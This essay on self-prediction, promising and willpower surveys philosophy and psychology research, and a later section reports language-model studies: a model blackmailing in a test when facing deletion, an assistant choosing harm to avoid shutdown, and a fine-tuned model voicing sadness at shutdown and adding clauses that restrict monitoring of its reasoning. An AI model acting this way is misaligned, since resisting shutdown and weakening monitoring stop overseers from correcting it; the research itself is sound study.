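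Suppose Owen promises to stop smoking, though the evidence suggests he probably won't. If he believes he will stop despite the evidence, he seems irrational. If he believes he probably won't, his promise seems insincere. Berislav Marušić raises this problem in *Evidence and Agency* (2015) for promises to give up smoking and vows of lifelong fidelity.

Owen could instead promise his daughter only that he will try. But *Promising to Try* (2015) reports that Marušić thinks this leads to another dilemma. If trying requires Owen to resist every temptation to smoke, he is still promising something that his evidence suggests he may not do. If trying requires less than that, he is promising her too little.

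Marušić's solution relies on Owen's decision being partly up to him. In an earlier article, *Promising against the Evidence* (2013), Marušić argues that when it is up to us whether we do something, our reasons for doing it partly determine whether it is rational to believe that we will. Owen's health and his daughter's wishes can therefore support his belief that he will stop, but not a neighbour's. The solution covers difficult things but not impossible ones, which Marušić explains aren't up to us in *evidence agency and bad faith*, an interview with 3:AM.

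Marušić's promiser cares whether the belief is true and means to make it true by acting, so this is different from recommending positive thinking. Many who defend believing without enough evidence appeal instead to the usefulness of the belief, whether or not it is true, as Gava points out in the lecture slides *Theoretical philosophy*.

Richard Moran drew a related contrast in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001). People can take an observer's stance towards themselves and look for evidence of what they believe or will do. They can also take a deliberative stance and make up their minds. A person asked whether she believes it will rain normally looks at the sky, and she learns what she believes by deciding whether it will rain. Similarly, Owen can normally say what he is going to do by deciding what to do.

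Moran discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has resolved to stop. If the gambler treats yesterday's resolution as a fact about his psychology and wonders whether it is strong enough to keep him from gambling, he overlooks his own part in keeping it, which is to go on deciding not to gamble.

Moran's contrast explains why "I probably won't" is an unsatisfactory answer for Owen to give his daughter. She wants to know what he has decided, but he has only estimated the odds. The contrast doesn't require him to ignore those odds while he decides, though. Hieronymi imagines someone who hasn't yet decided to adopt a child but is confident that she will, because her best friend confidently predicts it and she trusts the friend. As she comes to see the reasons for adopting, she doesn't need to forget the prediction. If anything, she will be more impressed by how well her friend knows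 her.

Owen's five failures are a harder test for Marušić. Owen presumably decided to stop each time and had good reasons, so his decision this time is weak evidence that he will succeed. Ruth's intention to finish likewise hardly distinguishes her from nurses who start and quit. Marušić can answer that he isn't treating the decision as evidence. As Hieronymi reads him, Marušić thinks Owen should treat his past failures as a sign of how hard stopping will be and plan accordingly, but not use them to predict that he will fail.

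Hieronymi doubts that the two uses can be kept apart, and Owen's case seems to support her. Buying nicotine patches and avoiding friends who smoke are worthwhile only because he might otherwise give in, and he can judge from his record how likely that is. The word "difficult" is also too vague to guide him, because something can take great effort and still be almost certain to succeed.

An evidentialist, who thinks people should believe only what their evidence supports, can avoid this problem. *The Promising Puzzle* defends the view that promising against the evidence is always morally problematic, but that people's evidence often supports success even when many others, or they themselves, have failed before. For example, Owen may have quit for longer each time, or recently moved out of a flat he shared with two smokers. If he has no such evidence, he could promise particular steps, such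 as attending a clinic every week and telling his daughter if he smokes. That would commit him to more than a vague promise to try, and she could check whether he had kept his promise.

If evidentialism is right, some people can't responsibly make promises that matter a great deal to them. A couple with good evidence that their marriage would fail would have to vow less than lifelong fidelity, or not marry. That is unwelcome, but someone who receives a promise may rely on it for years, so it seems reasonable to ask the promiser to have good grounds for it.

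Trying to stop can be worthwhile for Owen even if his chance of success is low. Suppose that he values stopping at 100 and another failed attempt at −5. By the decision rule, trying is worthwhile if his chance is above 5/105, or about 5 per cent. At 14 per cent, trying is worth about 10 on average. If he also promises his daughter that he will stop, her disappointment might lower the value of failure to −25. The promise would then have to roughly double his chance, to more than 28 per cent, to be better than trying without it. Unless it would do that, he has good reason to try without promising.

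### Whether deliberation crowds out prediction

Some philosophers make the stronger claim that people can't, or shouldn't, assign any probability to an act while they are choosing whether to do it. Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, proposed that no adequate model of a decision should contain the decision-maker's probabilities for her own acts. Isaac Levi defended a similar view, known by the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction".

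Spohn's simplest argument was that people don't need these probabilities to make a choice. A diner choosing between red and white wine needs to know how much she would enjoy each, but not how likely she is to order it.

He also had an argument about betting. Economists and philosophers often measure how probable someone thinks an event is by the bets they would accept. Suppose a bet costs $10 and pays $15 if the event happens. A person should buy it when they think the event has more than a two-thirds chance. Now suppose Dan prefers white wine to red by an amount worth $4 to him, and someone offers him this bet on his choosing red. If he buys it and chooses red, he gains $5, which more than makes up for the $4 he loses by not drinking white. If the bet instead costs $4 and pays $6, he can gain only $2, so he turns it down and drinks white.

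Both bets cost two thirds of their payout, so if Dan's decisions reflected a probability of his choosing red, he should treat the bets alike. He doesn't, because he cares about how much he can gain. Spohn concluded that Dan has no probability for his own choice that a bet could reveal.

Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), replied that this argument assumes Dan is certain he would choose red after buying the bet. If he had doubts, he might refuse to risk $10 for a possible gain of $5. Spohn can hardly show that such predictions are impossible by assuming that Dan is certain what he would choose.

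Levi's version goes further. Suppose Dan prefers white, and someone offers him a bet that he will choose white, at a price equal to the payout. Levi argued that Dan should be willing to pay that price, since he can buy the bet, choose white and lose nothing. That would imply that Dan is certain he will choose white. But on Levi's view, an act that someone is certain they won't do isn't a real option for them. Red would no longer be an option, and rules of rational choice would have no worse option to exclude. To avoid this result, Levi concluded that people shouldn't assign probabilities to the options they are choosing between.

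Rabinowicz objected that Dan's willingness to buy the bet and choose white together doesn't show that he would buy the bet on its own. Similarly, a driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but not to accelerate if he doubts that he will change lanes. Levi answered in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007) that Dan controls both the bet and the wine, which leaves no room for such doubts. He also accepted that people could assign probabilities to their options without contradicting themselves, but thought these probabilities would be useless in deliberation.

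In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek rejects the link between probabilities and bets that both betting arguments depend on. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight. If he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, he would lie awake worrying about it, and his confidence would drop. The bet would change the confidence it was supposed to measure, as a bet on one's own choice does. In *Levi on causal decision theory*, Joyce (2002) likewise criticises Levi for relying on a flawed model of how to measure belief.

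Hájek also thinks people have plenty of evidence about what they will choose. They know what they chose in similar situations, and they may notice themselves leaning one way. If someone is deciding between jobs at two universities and one dean raises the salary by $10,000, she may think it more likely that she will take that job, even though she is still deciding. A diner who hasn't picked a wine can be confident that she won't order a shot of petrol.

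These examples make it hard to believe that people have no probabilities for their present options. Spohn still has a point about how people should use those probabilities, because "I'll probably have the red" isn't in itself a reason to have the red. Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, also defend a core of the crowding-out view, though they think some of the dispute is about terminology.

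### Forecasts of later choices

Ruth can use her self-model without settling this dispute. In a passage that Rabinowicz quotes, Levi allows someone choosing now to assign probabilities to her later choices. She can predict these as she predicts other people's. Ledwig (2005), in *The no probabilities for acts-principle*, similarly argues that Spohn's principle is best read as applying to acts that a person can perform now, including those that extend into the future, and not to acts that will become possible only later.

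Spohn was more reluctant. He considered the remark that he was very unlikely to wear shorts outdoors next winter, and took it to mean that he was unlikely to face a situation in which wearing them would be best. That interpretation may be right for shorts, but it doesn't fit Ruth's prediction about studying, because she expects to face many evenings on which studying would be best and not to study on some of them.

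A complication is that her later acts depend on what she chooses now. She can finish the training only if she starts it. Suppose she thinks she has a 30 per cent chance of finishing if she starts, and a 15 per cent chance of finishing overall. Since she has no chance of finishing if she declines, she must think that the probability of her starting is

0.15 / 0.30 = 0.5

Levi and Spohn would object to this probability because it is for the choice she is making now, so they would also have to object to the figure of 15 per cent.

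But Ruth doesn't need that figure. In her decision rule, p is the chance that she would finish if she started, and she can estimate it without saying how likely she is to start. Levi and Spohn both allow probabilities of what would follow from each option, so she can estimate p from what she knows about herself and then decide.

Once Ruth has started, she has to make choices more often. On a Tuesday in November, she has to decide whether to revise that evening, and she may think that whatever she does tonight she will also do on later Tuesdays. Hájek uses a similar example, a choice between pizza and Chinese food, to show how much the crowding-out view rules out. If Ruth can't assign a probability to revising tonight, she can't assign one to revising next Tuesday either. But she can still ask how likely she is to pass if she revises tonight and if she doesn't.

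## When a prediction about oneself changes what one does

Ruth's prediction about whether she will finish her medical training may affect how much she studies, whereas a weather forecast doesn't affect the rain. An evening of revision seems worthwhile if she expects to become a doctor, but a waste of time if she expects to drop out. Her estimate of p, the probability that she finishes, may therefore change p.

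### Predictions that confirm themselves

Let p be the chance of finishing that Ruth predicts for herself, and let f(p) be her actual chance once she believes that prediction. Her prediction is correct only if p = f(p). A value of p that meets this condition is a fixed point, meaning a self-prediction that remains correct after it has influenced her.

Suppose that f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p. With no confidence, Ruth would have a 0.2 chance of finishing, and each extra 0.1 of confidence would add 0.05. If she predicts 0.8, her real chance is 0.6. If she notices this and lowers her prediction to 0.6, her real chance falls to 0.5, and as she keeps revising, it falls to 0.45 and on towards 0.4. If she starts at 0.1, her real chance is 0.25, and her predictions rise towards 0.4 as she revises them. Only a prediction of 0.4 equals the real chance it produces, because 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4.

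This complicates the decision rule, which treated the true p as a single number. Ruth's threshold for starting is 0.375. If she predicts 0.4, she has a 0.4 chance of finishing, and starting is worth 40 − 36 = +4. If she predicts 0.3, her chance is 0.35, and starting is worth 35 − 39 = −4. Her abilities are the same in both cases, but doubting herself a little more lowers her chance of finishing enough to make starting a bad bet.

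Suppose Dan packs his gym bag and arranges to meet a friend there only when he thinks he will probably go. As a result, his chance of going on a given day is 0.9 if he predicts 0.5 or higher, and 0.1 if he predicts less. Predictions of 0.1 and 0.9 are then both fixed points. His attendance record would support whichever one he held, so he can't choose between them on accuracy alone.

One missed visit can move Dan from the higher rate of attendance to the lower. Suppose he is 80 per cent sure that he goes nine times in ten, and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that he goes one time in ten. His prediction for the next visit is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. That is above 0.5, so his real chance of going is 0.9. Then he misses a day. Someone who rarely goes is nine times as likely to miss, so his odds of being a regular drop from 4:1 to 4:9, and his prediction drops to about 0.35. That is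 below 0.5, so his real chance is now 0.1. If he happens to go next time, his confidence returns to 80 per cent. If he misses again, he will need two visits in a row to get it back.

Dan's arithmetic is correct, but he treats his attendance as a fixed trait. If he knew how much his own prediction affected whether he went, he could see the miss as the one in ten that even a regular should expect, and pack his bag as usual.

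Confidence can also make success less likely. Someone who relaxes when they expect to succeed might have f(p) = 0.8 − 0.5p, which has a fixed point at about 0.53. If f has no jumps, it has at least one fixed point, because f(p) can't be below p when p is 0 or above p when p is 1, so the two must be equal somewhere. If f has a jump, there may be no fixed point. For example, a contrary person who does something 90 per cent of the time when they predict a probability below 0.5, and 10 per cent of the time otherwise, can't predict their own behaviour correctly.

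People can reach a fixed point without looking for one. In the comments on *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (John_Maxwell, 2019), the AI researcher Abram Demski imagines someone who often asks a prediction machine what they will do, and tends to do what it predicts if they can. The predictions make the person a little more regular and so easier to predict, and the machine settles on the predictions that work best as suggestions. Demski argues that together they end up searching for a fixed point unintentionally. A person with a self-model both makes the predictions and acts on them.

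### Willpower as self-prediction

Minsky's traits, which become truer because people like seeing them confirmed, form a loop of this kind. *Self-Models and Self-Consistency*, another section of Minsky's *Emotion Machine* draft, gives a further reason to act in line with one's self-image. People need to be able to rely on themselves even more than on their friends, and perhaps the simplest way to do this is to behave like the caricature they have drawn of themselves. But the loop doesn't favour good traits. If people like being right, "I never finish anything" could become truer in the same way as "I finish things".

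Ainslie's account of willpower gives the loop a sharper motive. Ainslie (2009), in *Recursive Self-Prediction in Self-Control and its Failure*, starts from the finding that people and animals discount delayed rewards hyperbolically, which means that a reward's value is roughly

full value / (constant + impatience × delay)

The discount curve is steep at short delays, so people can come to value a small reward more than a larger, later one when the small one is about to become available. Present bias produces the same reversal. Ainslie argues that people manage to resist because they come to see today's choice as a test of how they will choose in future. One piece of chocolate adds no weight that a dieter could detect, but after eating it she no longer expects to stick to her diet.

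This could get Dan to the gym without a penalty. On Monday he is 1.2 better off at home, but every later workout also looks worth 1.2 to him. He will therefore go if going on Monday raises the number of later visits he expects to make by more than one. Suppose he has ten later visits planned, and expects to make nine of them if he goes on Monday but only six if he skips. The three extra visits are worth 3.6 to him, which is more than the 1.2 he gives up by going.

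Now suppose that Monday is Dan's birthday. He decides that missing the gym on a birthday is no evidence of what he will do on ordinary Mondays, so skipping this visit would no longer lead him to miss later ones, and he stays at home. Ainslie's dieter finds a similar loophole. She knows that she may later judge that using it was a lapse, and this makes her less confident that she will keep to her diet, even before she eats anything. She then has less reason to resist, because she has less confidence to lose.

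This is why Ainslie thinks people cling to bright lines, boundaries that they can't shift a little without inviting further shifts. A recovering alcoholic has a bright line between no drinking and some drinking, but a dieter has only the limits of a particular diet and can always find another one. Some bright lines feel like facts about the body. Many recovering alcoholics have believed that a single drink sets off an irresistible craving, but Ainslie cites a 1977 comparison of two experiments in which craving depended on whether people believed they had drunk alcohol, not on whether they had.

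When enough depends on a rule, people may stop seeing it as a resolution and start seeing it as part of their character, as in "I am not the kind of person who…" They then have much more to lose from a single lapse. Ainslie compares them to early Calvinists, for whom any sin could be a sign that God had already damned them. After a lapse, people who see a rule this way can give up the belief about their character, accept what the lapse implies, or find a reason why it doesn't count. Ainslie thinks finding an excuse is usually the easiest, which would make strict self-images a great source of hypocrisy.

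Self-prediction can also strengthen a temptation. Someone who thinks they might give in to a craving has a reason to prepare for eating or drinking. The preparation increases their appetite, which makes giving in more likely. Ainslie expects this effect to be worst when resolve is weak or moderate, because people who aren't trying to resist keep their appetite satisfied, and people who are certain they will resist don't prepare to give in.

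Experiments support part of this theory. Ainslie describes a study by Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello in which students chose between a smaller amount of money or pizza now and a larger amount a week later. Students who made all five weekly choices in the first week were much more likely to wait than students who chose afresh each week, and rats choosing between amounts of sugar water did the same. But anyone with present bias should behave like this, because four of the five choices concern later weeks. For the theory to hold, people must feel bound when nothing binds them. In the closest test of this, Kirby and Guastello suggested to students that each week's choice predicted the next ones. This made the students moderately more patient, though some may have taken the suggestion as a hint about how to behave.

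Ainslie concedes that controlled experiments can't observe the loop itself, and argues for it with thought experiments. The account is plausible and explains why one biscuit can end a diet, but nobody has measured how much of ordinary self-control works this way.

### A reputation with oneself

Dan has lived with himself for years, so it isn't obvious why he should learn anything new from one more Monday. The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole proposed an answer in *Willpower and Personal Rules* (2004). In their model, people later remember what they did but not how strongly they were tempted or what moved them. They have to infer their willpower from what they did, and because they know they will do so, they have a reason to resist temptation.

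Suppose Dan's β is either 0.6 (weak willpower) or 0.8 (strong willpower). At 0.8, he would value the workout at 6.4, more than the effort of 6, and would go without any further reason. On Monday he can feel that his willpower is weak, but by next month he will have forgotten the feeling and will consider both values equally likely, unless his record gives him reason to think otherwise. Next month he will also have a chance to join a running club. On Monday, joining is worth 3 to him before he discounts it, even if his willpower is weak. But when the day comes, the effort will be immediate, so he will join only if he thinks there is at least a 40 per cent chance that his willpower is strong.

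If Dan skips the gym, he will later conclude that his willpower is weak and won't join the club. If he goes, he will still think there is a 50 per cent chance that his willpower is strong, because he would have gone whether it was strong or weak. Keeping that belief is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to him on Monday, which is more than the 1.2 he would gain by staying at home, so he goes. If he had already been certain that his willpower was weak, one visit wouldn't have changed his mind, and he would have stayed at home.

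Bénabou and Tirole also explain how self-control can go too far. Dan may go to the gym with a fever if he expects to remember later that he skipped but not that he was ill. They apply the same reasoning to misers, workaholics and people with anorexia, who follow rules that no longer benefit them because breaking one would seem to reveal too much weakness of will. Outside pressure weakens the mechanism. If a trainer had made Dan go to the gym, his going would be no evidence of willpower.

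The model depends on people remembering their actions accurately, but Sawa and colleagues found that people remember their losing choices slightly less well than their winning ones. If Dan can expect to forget a missed visit, missing it does less damage to his reputation with himself, so he has less reason to go. Forgetting his failures may therefore protect his confidence while weakening his self-control.

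### Asking people what they will do

Psychologists can test whether predictions affect conduct by asking some people to predict what they will do, then comparing their behaviour with that of people who weren't asked. In an experiment Steven Sherman published in 1980, 49 per cent of the people asked for a prediction said they would agree to spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society. When someone later made the request, 31 per cent of all those who had been asked for a prediction agreed, compared with 4 per cent of those who hadn't.

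Sherman called such errors "self-erasing". The prediction of 49 per cent was 45 points above what people did unprompted, but only 18 points above what they did after predicting. If this is common, studies that compare people's predictions of their own good behaviour with what they do afterwards will underestimate how overconfident they would have been had predicting not changed their behaviour.

Later experiments found much smaller effects. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood and colleagues, 2016) combined 116 tests of asking people to state an intention or predict their behaviour. The average effect was 0.24 standard deviations, compared with about 1.3 for Sherman's result. If half of people would do something anyway, an effect of 0.24 means that roughly ten more in every hundred do it. The analysis included only published studies, and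 journals tend to prefer studies that find an effect. A statistical correction for missing studies reduced the average to 0.15.

Other reviews looked at health and included questions about attitudes and past behaviour as well as predictions. *Can answering questions change health behaviours?*, by Wilding, Conner and colleagues, found an average effect of 0.14 across 96 studies, though the size of the effect varied with the studies' risk of bias. The strongest evidence against the effect comes from *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, by Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020), which combined 43 randomised trials with about 104,000 people. The average effect was 0.06, or two to three extra people in every hundred. It was 0.09 in the 37 trials whose researchers hadn't registered a plan in advance, and −0.02 (with a margin of error from −0.07 to 0.04) in the six that had, which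 included about 59,000 people.

Registering a plan makes it harder to pick out a favourable result afterwards, so those six trials deserve extra weight. They may still understate the effect of making a prediction. By far the largest trial posted questionnaires about bowel screening to nearly 20,000 people, and its results included people who threw the questionnaire away and so made no prediction. Results also differed by behaviour, averaging 0.50 for flossing and 0.21 for physical activity, though few people took part in those trials and none of the newer, more careful ones covered either behaviour. In a commentary on the earlier reviews, Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016) concluded that the case for using such questions in public health was limited.

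These trials compare making a prediction with not making one, whereas f(p) describes what happens when the prediction is higher or lower. To measure f, researchers would need to raise some people's honest expectations, lower others', and compare what the two groups did. A stranger's questionnaire is also a weak test of the effect of a question that Ruth will ask herself for years. But nothing in these trials suggests that she could raise her chance of finishing much just by predicting that she will.

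### Actions as beliefs that come true

A language model is a program that learns to predict the next piece of a text. When it runs, each prediction becomes the next piece. If the text is a command to other software, the prediction may delete a file or send an email, so predicting and acting are unusually close in such a system.

A 2026 proposal generalizes this by defining an action as a belief that becomes more likely to be true when the agent holds it. "I will pick up that glass of water" is an action because whenever a person firmly believes it, they pick up the glass. A goal is something the agent expects and that depends on its actions, such as "I will not be thirsty". "The sun will rise" isn't a goal, since it will happen whatever the agent does. On this view, an agent's predictions about itself are enough to explain what it does, without a separate store of desires.

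The definition is too broad. It includes "I will not be thirsty", which becomes more likely when a person believes it but is a result of drinking rather than an action. The proposal therefore counts only a minimal set of beliefs about the agent itself, through which the agent has all its other effects on the world. This doesn't exclude Ainslie's example of a comedian who expects to panic on stage. That expectation is about the comedian and makes panic more likely, but the comedian doesn't choose to panic.

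It also leaves out goals that seem unlikely at first. Most Olympic medallists presumably didn't expect a medal when they began training. The proposal suggests that they had a built-in bias towards believing they would win one, strong enough to make their beliefs about diet and exercise fit, but it has no full mathematical account of how such a bias would work.

The two fixed points raise a more basic difficulty. When Dan can make either "I will go" or "I will stay at home" true by believing it, prediction alone can't select one. Dan has a reason to prefer going, since it would be better for him. But a pure predictor would have to settle on one through some accident of its history, or because one belief was easier to hold.

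The proposal's main example is Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google language model that sometimes identifies a test as artificial and then behaves unethically in it anyway. This makes sense if the model is continuing the story in the way that fits best, since blackmail seems to fit a scene in which an AI faces deletion and has compromising information at hand. But a system with settled preferences could do the same thing if harm in a simulation didn't matter to it, so the example doesn't show that the model is only predicting.

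### Changing a language model's self-description

Experimenters can replace a language model's description of itself and leave nearly everything else unchanged, which they can't do with Ruth. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports experiments in which researchers told a model either its real name or the name of a competitor's model, then had it pair the two names with words such as "good" and "bad". The model favoured whichever one it had been told it was, even when that was false.

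*The Artificial Self* (2026) placed an AI assistant with an assigned goal in a fictional workplace, where it had to choose between a harmful act and letting the company shut it down, which would end its work on the goal. The experimenters varied both the goal and the description of what the assistant was. Changing the description altered how often the assistant chose the harmful act by about as much as changing the goal did.

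That is a large effect for a few sentences of self-description, but it is hard to say what caused it. A description of an AI's identity can imply how that AI should behave, just as an actor told "you are a soldier" can infer how the character should act. The model may also have been playing the role its instructions described, without any lasting change to how it represented itself.

Training has wider effects than an instruction because it changes the model's internal settings. In *Consciousness Cluster*, Chua, Betley and colleagues (2026) took GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025 that normally denies being conscious, and trained it on 600 short examples to say that it was conscious and had feelings, while still calling itself an AI. They then tested it on 20 preferences that the examples didn't mention. The trained model sometimes expressed sadness about being shut down, objected to people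 monitoring its reasoning, and asked for more autonomy, a lasting memory and moral consideration. They saw no clear change on some topics, such as wanting a physical body.

Most of these tests measured the model's statements, but a few measured its actions. In one, a simulated colleague asked it to contribute to a proposal for monitoring the reasoning of AI systems, and it sometimes openly added clauses that restricted the monitoring. Chua and colleagues never saw it sabotage a task, and it kept helping even with work it said conflicted with its preferences.

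Two open models, Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1, shifted in the same directions but less strongly. GPT-4.1 without this training also shifted in those directions when instructed to act as if it were conscious, and much more strongly than the trained model. Role-play is therefore a serious possible explanation for the trained model's shift too. A version trained to claim that it was a conscious human behaved somewhat differently, so the results don't come only from imitating people.

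A commenter on *Consciousness Cluster* argued that the preferences were hardly new, since GPT-4.1 may already have held that a conscious being shouldn't be deleted or spied on. The training would then only have given it a reason to apply this view to itself. One can test this by asking the original model how people should treat another AI that is definitely conscious. If the commenter is right, the experiment is a clear example of a self-model affecting conduct, because the model acted differently after its answer to "what am I?" changed, while its general views stayed the same. Ainslie describes a similar change in people who become vegetarian. Someone who does it to save resources can backslide without much distress, but someone who comes to believe that animals are fellow souls may start to find meat disgusting.

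Changing how a model describes itself can also affect its performance on unrelated tasks. Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba (2026), in *When AI Says It Feels*, trained five small language models using questions such as "Do you fear death?" Each model's original version scored the answers, giving higher rewards to those that expressed feelings, intentions and self-awareness more strongly. The researchers trained a second set of models with the rewards reversed, which made them more machine-like, and compared the two sets on standard tests. The models trained to be more human-like were less likely to agree with the user on questions designed to make them do so, and showed less bias when a question contained enough information to settle the answer, but they answered less truthfully.

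The reversed training controls for damage that any extra training might do, but a gap between the two sets could come from the human-like training, the machine-like training or both. The rewards also favoured strong expression over distant, cautious answers. A model might therefore resist a pushy user and state more falsehoods simply because it has learned to commit to its answers, regardless of what it has learned to say about having a self.

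None of these experiments measured f(p) for a language model. Researchers could do so by telling copies of one model that they have a 10, 50 or 90 per cent chance of completing a long task, checking that each copy's own forecast moves accordingly, and counting how many finish. Training a model on its real success rate would be less reliable, because the training can change the behaviour that the rate describes.

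## Whether better self-knowledge makes lives go better

Ruth could be wrong about whether she would finish, how she would feel as a doctor and what she would want by then. It seems obvious that mistakes like these cause suffering that better self-knowledge would prevent. But for that to be true in her case, four things have to be true:

1. Her self-model is wrong. She thinks she has a 70 per cent chance of finishing, and the real figure is 30.
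2. The error changes her choice. With the right figure, she would have stayed a nurse.
3. The choice makes her life worse than staying a nurse would have.
4. She could have known better. An old transcript or a frank friend would have moved her estimate, and she would have acted on the new one.

People can make large errors about themselves without all of this happening. Widows in the German survey expected to recover more slowly than they did, but the error may not have affected any decision. Gym members bought contracts that didn't suit them, but researchers measured how much money they lost, not whether they were unhappy. Couples applying for marriage licences knew the divorce rate and ignored it, so the right information might not have changed anything.

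Studies that only observe people can show that a self-model is wrong by comparing forecasts with what happens. They can sometimes show that the error changed a choice, when the options are simple, such as two gym prices. They are much worse at showing that the choice did harm, because researchers can't see how Ruth's life would have gone under the option she doesn't choose, and nurses who leave to train differ in many ways from nurses who stay. To find out whether better self-knowledge would have helped, researchers would have to give it to some people and not to others.

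Most research has asked an easier question, which is whether people who see themselves accurately are happier than people who don't.

### The case for helpful illusions

In 1988, the psychologists Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown argued that most well-adjusted people see themselves and their future too favourably, and that these illusions help them. Psychologists call the tendency to see oneself too favourably "self-enhancement".

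*Self-enhancement and psychological adjustment* (Dufner, Gebauer and colleagues, 2019), the largest summary of the evidence, combined 299 samples totalling 126,916 people. Self-enhancers, who exaggerate their own good qualities, tended to report better personal adjustment, which covered life satisfaction, good and bad moods, and depression. Their friends and acquaintances gave more mixed reports. People who exaggerated their competence and drive struck others as more capable but less warm, while people who exaggerated their kindness struck others as warmer.

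Replication Index's *Self-enhancement* objects that most studies in this literature used self-ratings to measure both the illusion and happiness. Someone who gives high ratings on every questionnaire will look both self-enhancing and happy. Happiness may also lead people to think well of themselves, rather than the other way round.

Even with perfect measurements, the raw correlation would mislead. Let S be a person's view of their own intelligence and A their actual intelligence, both in standard deviations from the average. A simple measure of self-enhancement is S − A. Suppose that happiness has a correlation of 0.3 with S, and that once S is known, A makes no difference. Two people with the same high opinion of themselves would then be equally happy on average, even if one of them deserved it and the other didn't. If S and A correlate 0.29, which is the average Zell and Krizan found for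 abilities, the correlation between self-enhancement and happiness is

0.3 × √((1 − 0.29) / 2) ≈ 0.18

Suppose people with high opinions of themselves are happier, whether or not those opinions are accurate. People who overrate themselves tend to have high opinions of themselves, so a researcher would find that they are happier too, even though their error did not contribute to their happiness.

To show that people are happier because they overestimate their intelligence, a researcher has to find that, among equally intelligent people, those who rate their intelligence higher are happier. The researcher also has to find that, among people who rate their intelligence the same, the less intelligent are happier, since they overestimate themselves more.

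If accuracy helps, happiness should instead peak where S equals A and fall on either side. The simplest formula for this is

happiness = c − k(S − A)² = c − kS² + 2kSA − kA²

where c is the happiness of someone with no illusions and k is the harm that errors do. Researchers can therefore fit happiness to S, A, their squares and their product, and see which theory the resulting surface resembles. This is called response surface analysis.

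### Tests of accuracy

In *Is accurate, positive, or inflated self-perception most advantageous for psychological adjustment?*, Humberg, Dufner and colleagues (2019) used this method to compare six hypotheses in five studies with 2,823 people. The results mostly supported the simplest hypothesis, that people who think they are more intelligent are better adjusted, whether or not they are right.

In *The Association Between Adjustment and Self-Insight into Emotional and Cognitive Abilities* (2018), Chong He and Stéphane Côté proposed to test people's abilities, ask how good they thought those abilities were, and have them keep a daily diary of their adjustment for a week. They registered this plan before collecting any data. According to Mindful's *How Much Self-Knowledge Is Too Much?*, 1,044 volunteers took the tests and estimated how many items they had got right.

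The results, published in 2019, supported none of the theories that He and Côté tested. People with accurate views of their abilities weren't better adjusted, and the study didn't support a benefit from high self-views or high ability either. The Varsity's *Self-insight is not as important as your teachers have said* (2019) reports the researchers' conclusion that telling students and workers about their abilities may not improve their adjustment. They inferred this from differences between people and didn't test the effect of giving such feedback.

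The two studies disagree about whether a high opinion of oneself goes with being better adjusted, but neither found that accuracy does. *A Test of Competing Models of Empathic Accuracy*, a later preregistered study of 1,126 Canadian undergraduates and 2,205 people who knew them, suggests that the answer depends on what researchers count as a good life. Students who were better at reading other people's emotions had more satisfying relationships, according to the students and those who knew them. Students who merely thought they were good at it were more satisfied with their lives. A person could have the skill without knowing it and still get on well with people, so this study doesn't show a benefit of self-knowledge either.

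This is evidence against the idea that self-knowledge makes people happier in general, but weaker evidence against the suffering claim, which is about a few important decisions. Suppose that half the population has poor self-knowledge, and that it has led one in ten of them into a choice that leaves them one standard deviation less happy. That would be a lot of avoidable suffering, but the average difference between the two halves would be only 0.1 standard deviations. A simple comparison of 1,044 people would miss a difference that small nearly two times in three.

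These studies also mostly measured whether people knew their abilities, which is only part of what Ruth needs to know. She could guess her score on a reasoning test exactly and still not know whether she gives up on things.

Whether an illusion does harm also depends on what it leads a person to do. Dunning, quoted in Mindful, thinks that overconfidence can help people who face extreme challenges or are trying to persuade others, but can ruin people, such as gamblers, who take on something they are bound to fail at. An illusion could therefore make Ruth happier every day until she has to decide about medical school, and then lead her to waste several years.

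### Letting a coin decide

In *Heads or Tails*, the economist Steven Levitt (2020) tested whether major choices make people happier, using a website where people who couldn't make up their minds tossed a virtual coin to decide. The site recorded 22,511 usable tosses over about a year, including 2,186 about quitting a job, 1,686 about ending a relationship and 1,203 about going back to school. Levitt surveyed the participants two and six months later, and also surveyed a friend or relative if they had named one.

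Many people followed the coin toss. After two months, those assigned by the toss to make a change were 25 percentage points more likely to have made one than those assigned to stay as they were. For important decisions, such as quitting a job, the difference was 11 points.

Because the coin was random, the two groups should have been alike before the toss. Among people with important decisions to make, those told to change were happier six months later. But people undecided enough to obey a coin should have been about equally happy either way if they had weighed their options correctly. Levitt therefore concluded that people may be too cautious about changing their lives.

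To estimate how much happier the change made people, Levitt divided the difference in average happiness between the two groups by the difference in the share who made it. He reasoned that the coin toss changed what only about 11 in every 100 people did, so those 11 must account for the whole difference in happiness. If the group told to change were 0.1 points happier on average, those 11 would have gained an average of about 0.9 points.

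The same division also multiplies any bias by nine. Only about 58 per cent of people who hadn't named a friend or relative answered at least one survey, and fewer answered at six months than at two. If people who quit their jobs and regretted it were less likely to reply, quitting would look better than it was. People who obeyed the coin might also exaggerate how well things had turned out. Levitt looked for such problems and thought they were more likely to inflate the estimate of the coin's effect on choices than the estimate of the choices' effect on happiness.

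The sample also limits how far the result applies. Many people found the site through the *Freakonomics* podcast and blog, Reddit or economics blogs, and all the participants were willing to consider letting a coin decide. Most people in steady jobs and marriages aren't undecided about leaving them, and the study doesn't show what would happen if they left.

Levitt also asked people before the toss how likely they were to make the change. On important decisions, people who gave a figure 10 percentage points higher were only about 6 points more likely to make it. On minor decisions, such as going on a diet, the difference was about 3 points. Unbiased forecasts would have given a difference of 10 points in both cases. The result of the toss must have made some forecasts wrong, but probably not enough of them to explain the shortfall. If the toss had determined 11 per cent of important decisions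 at random, otherwise perfect forecasts would still have given a difference of about 9 points.

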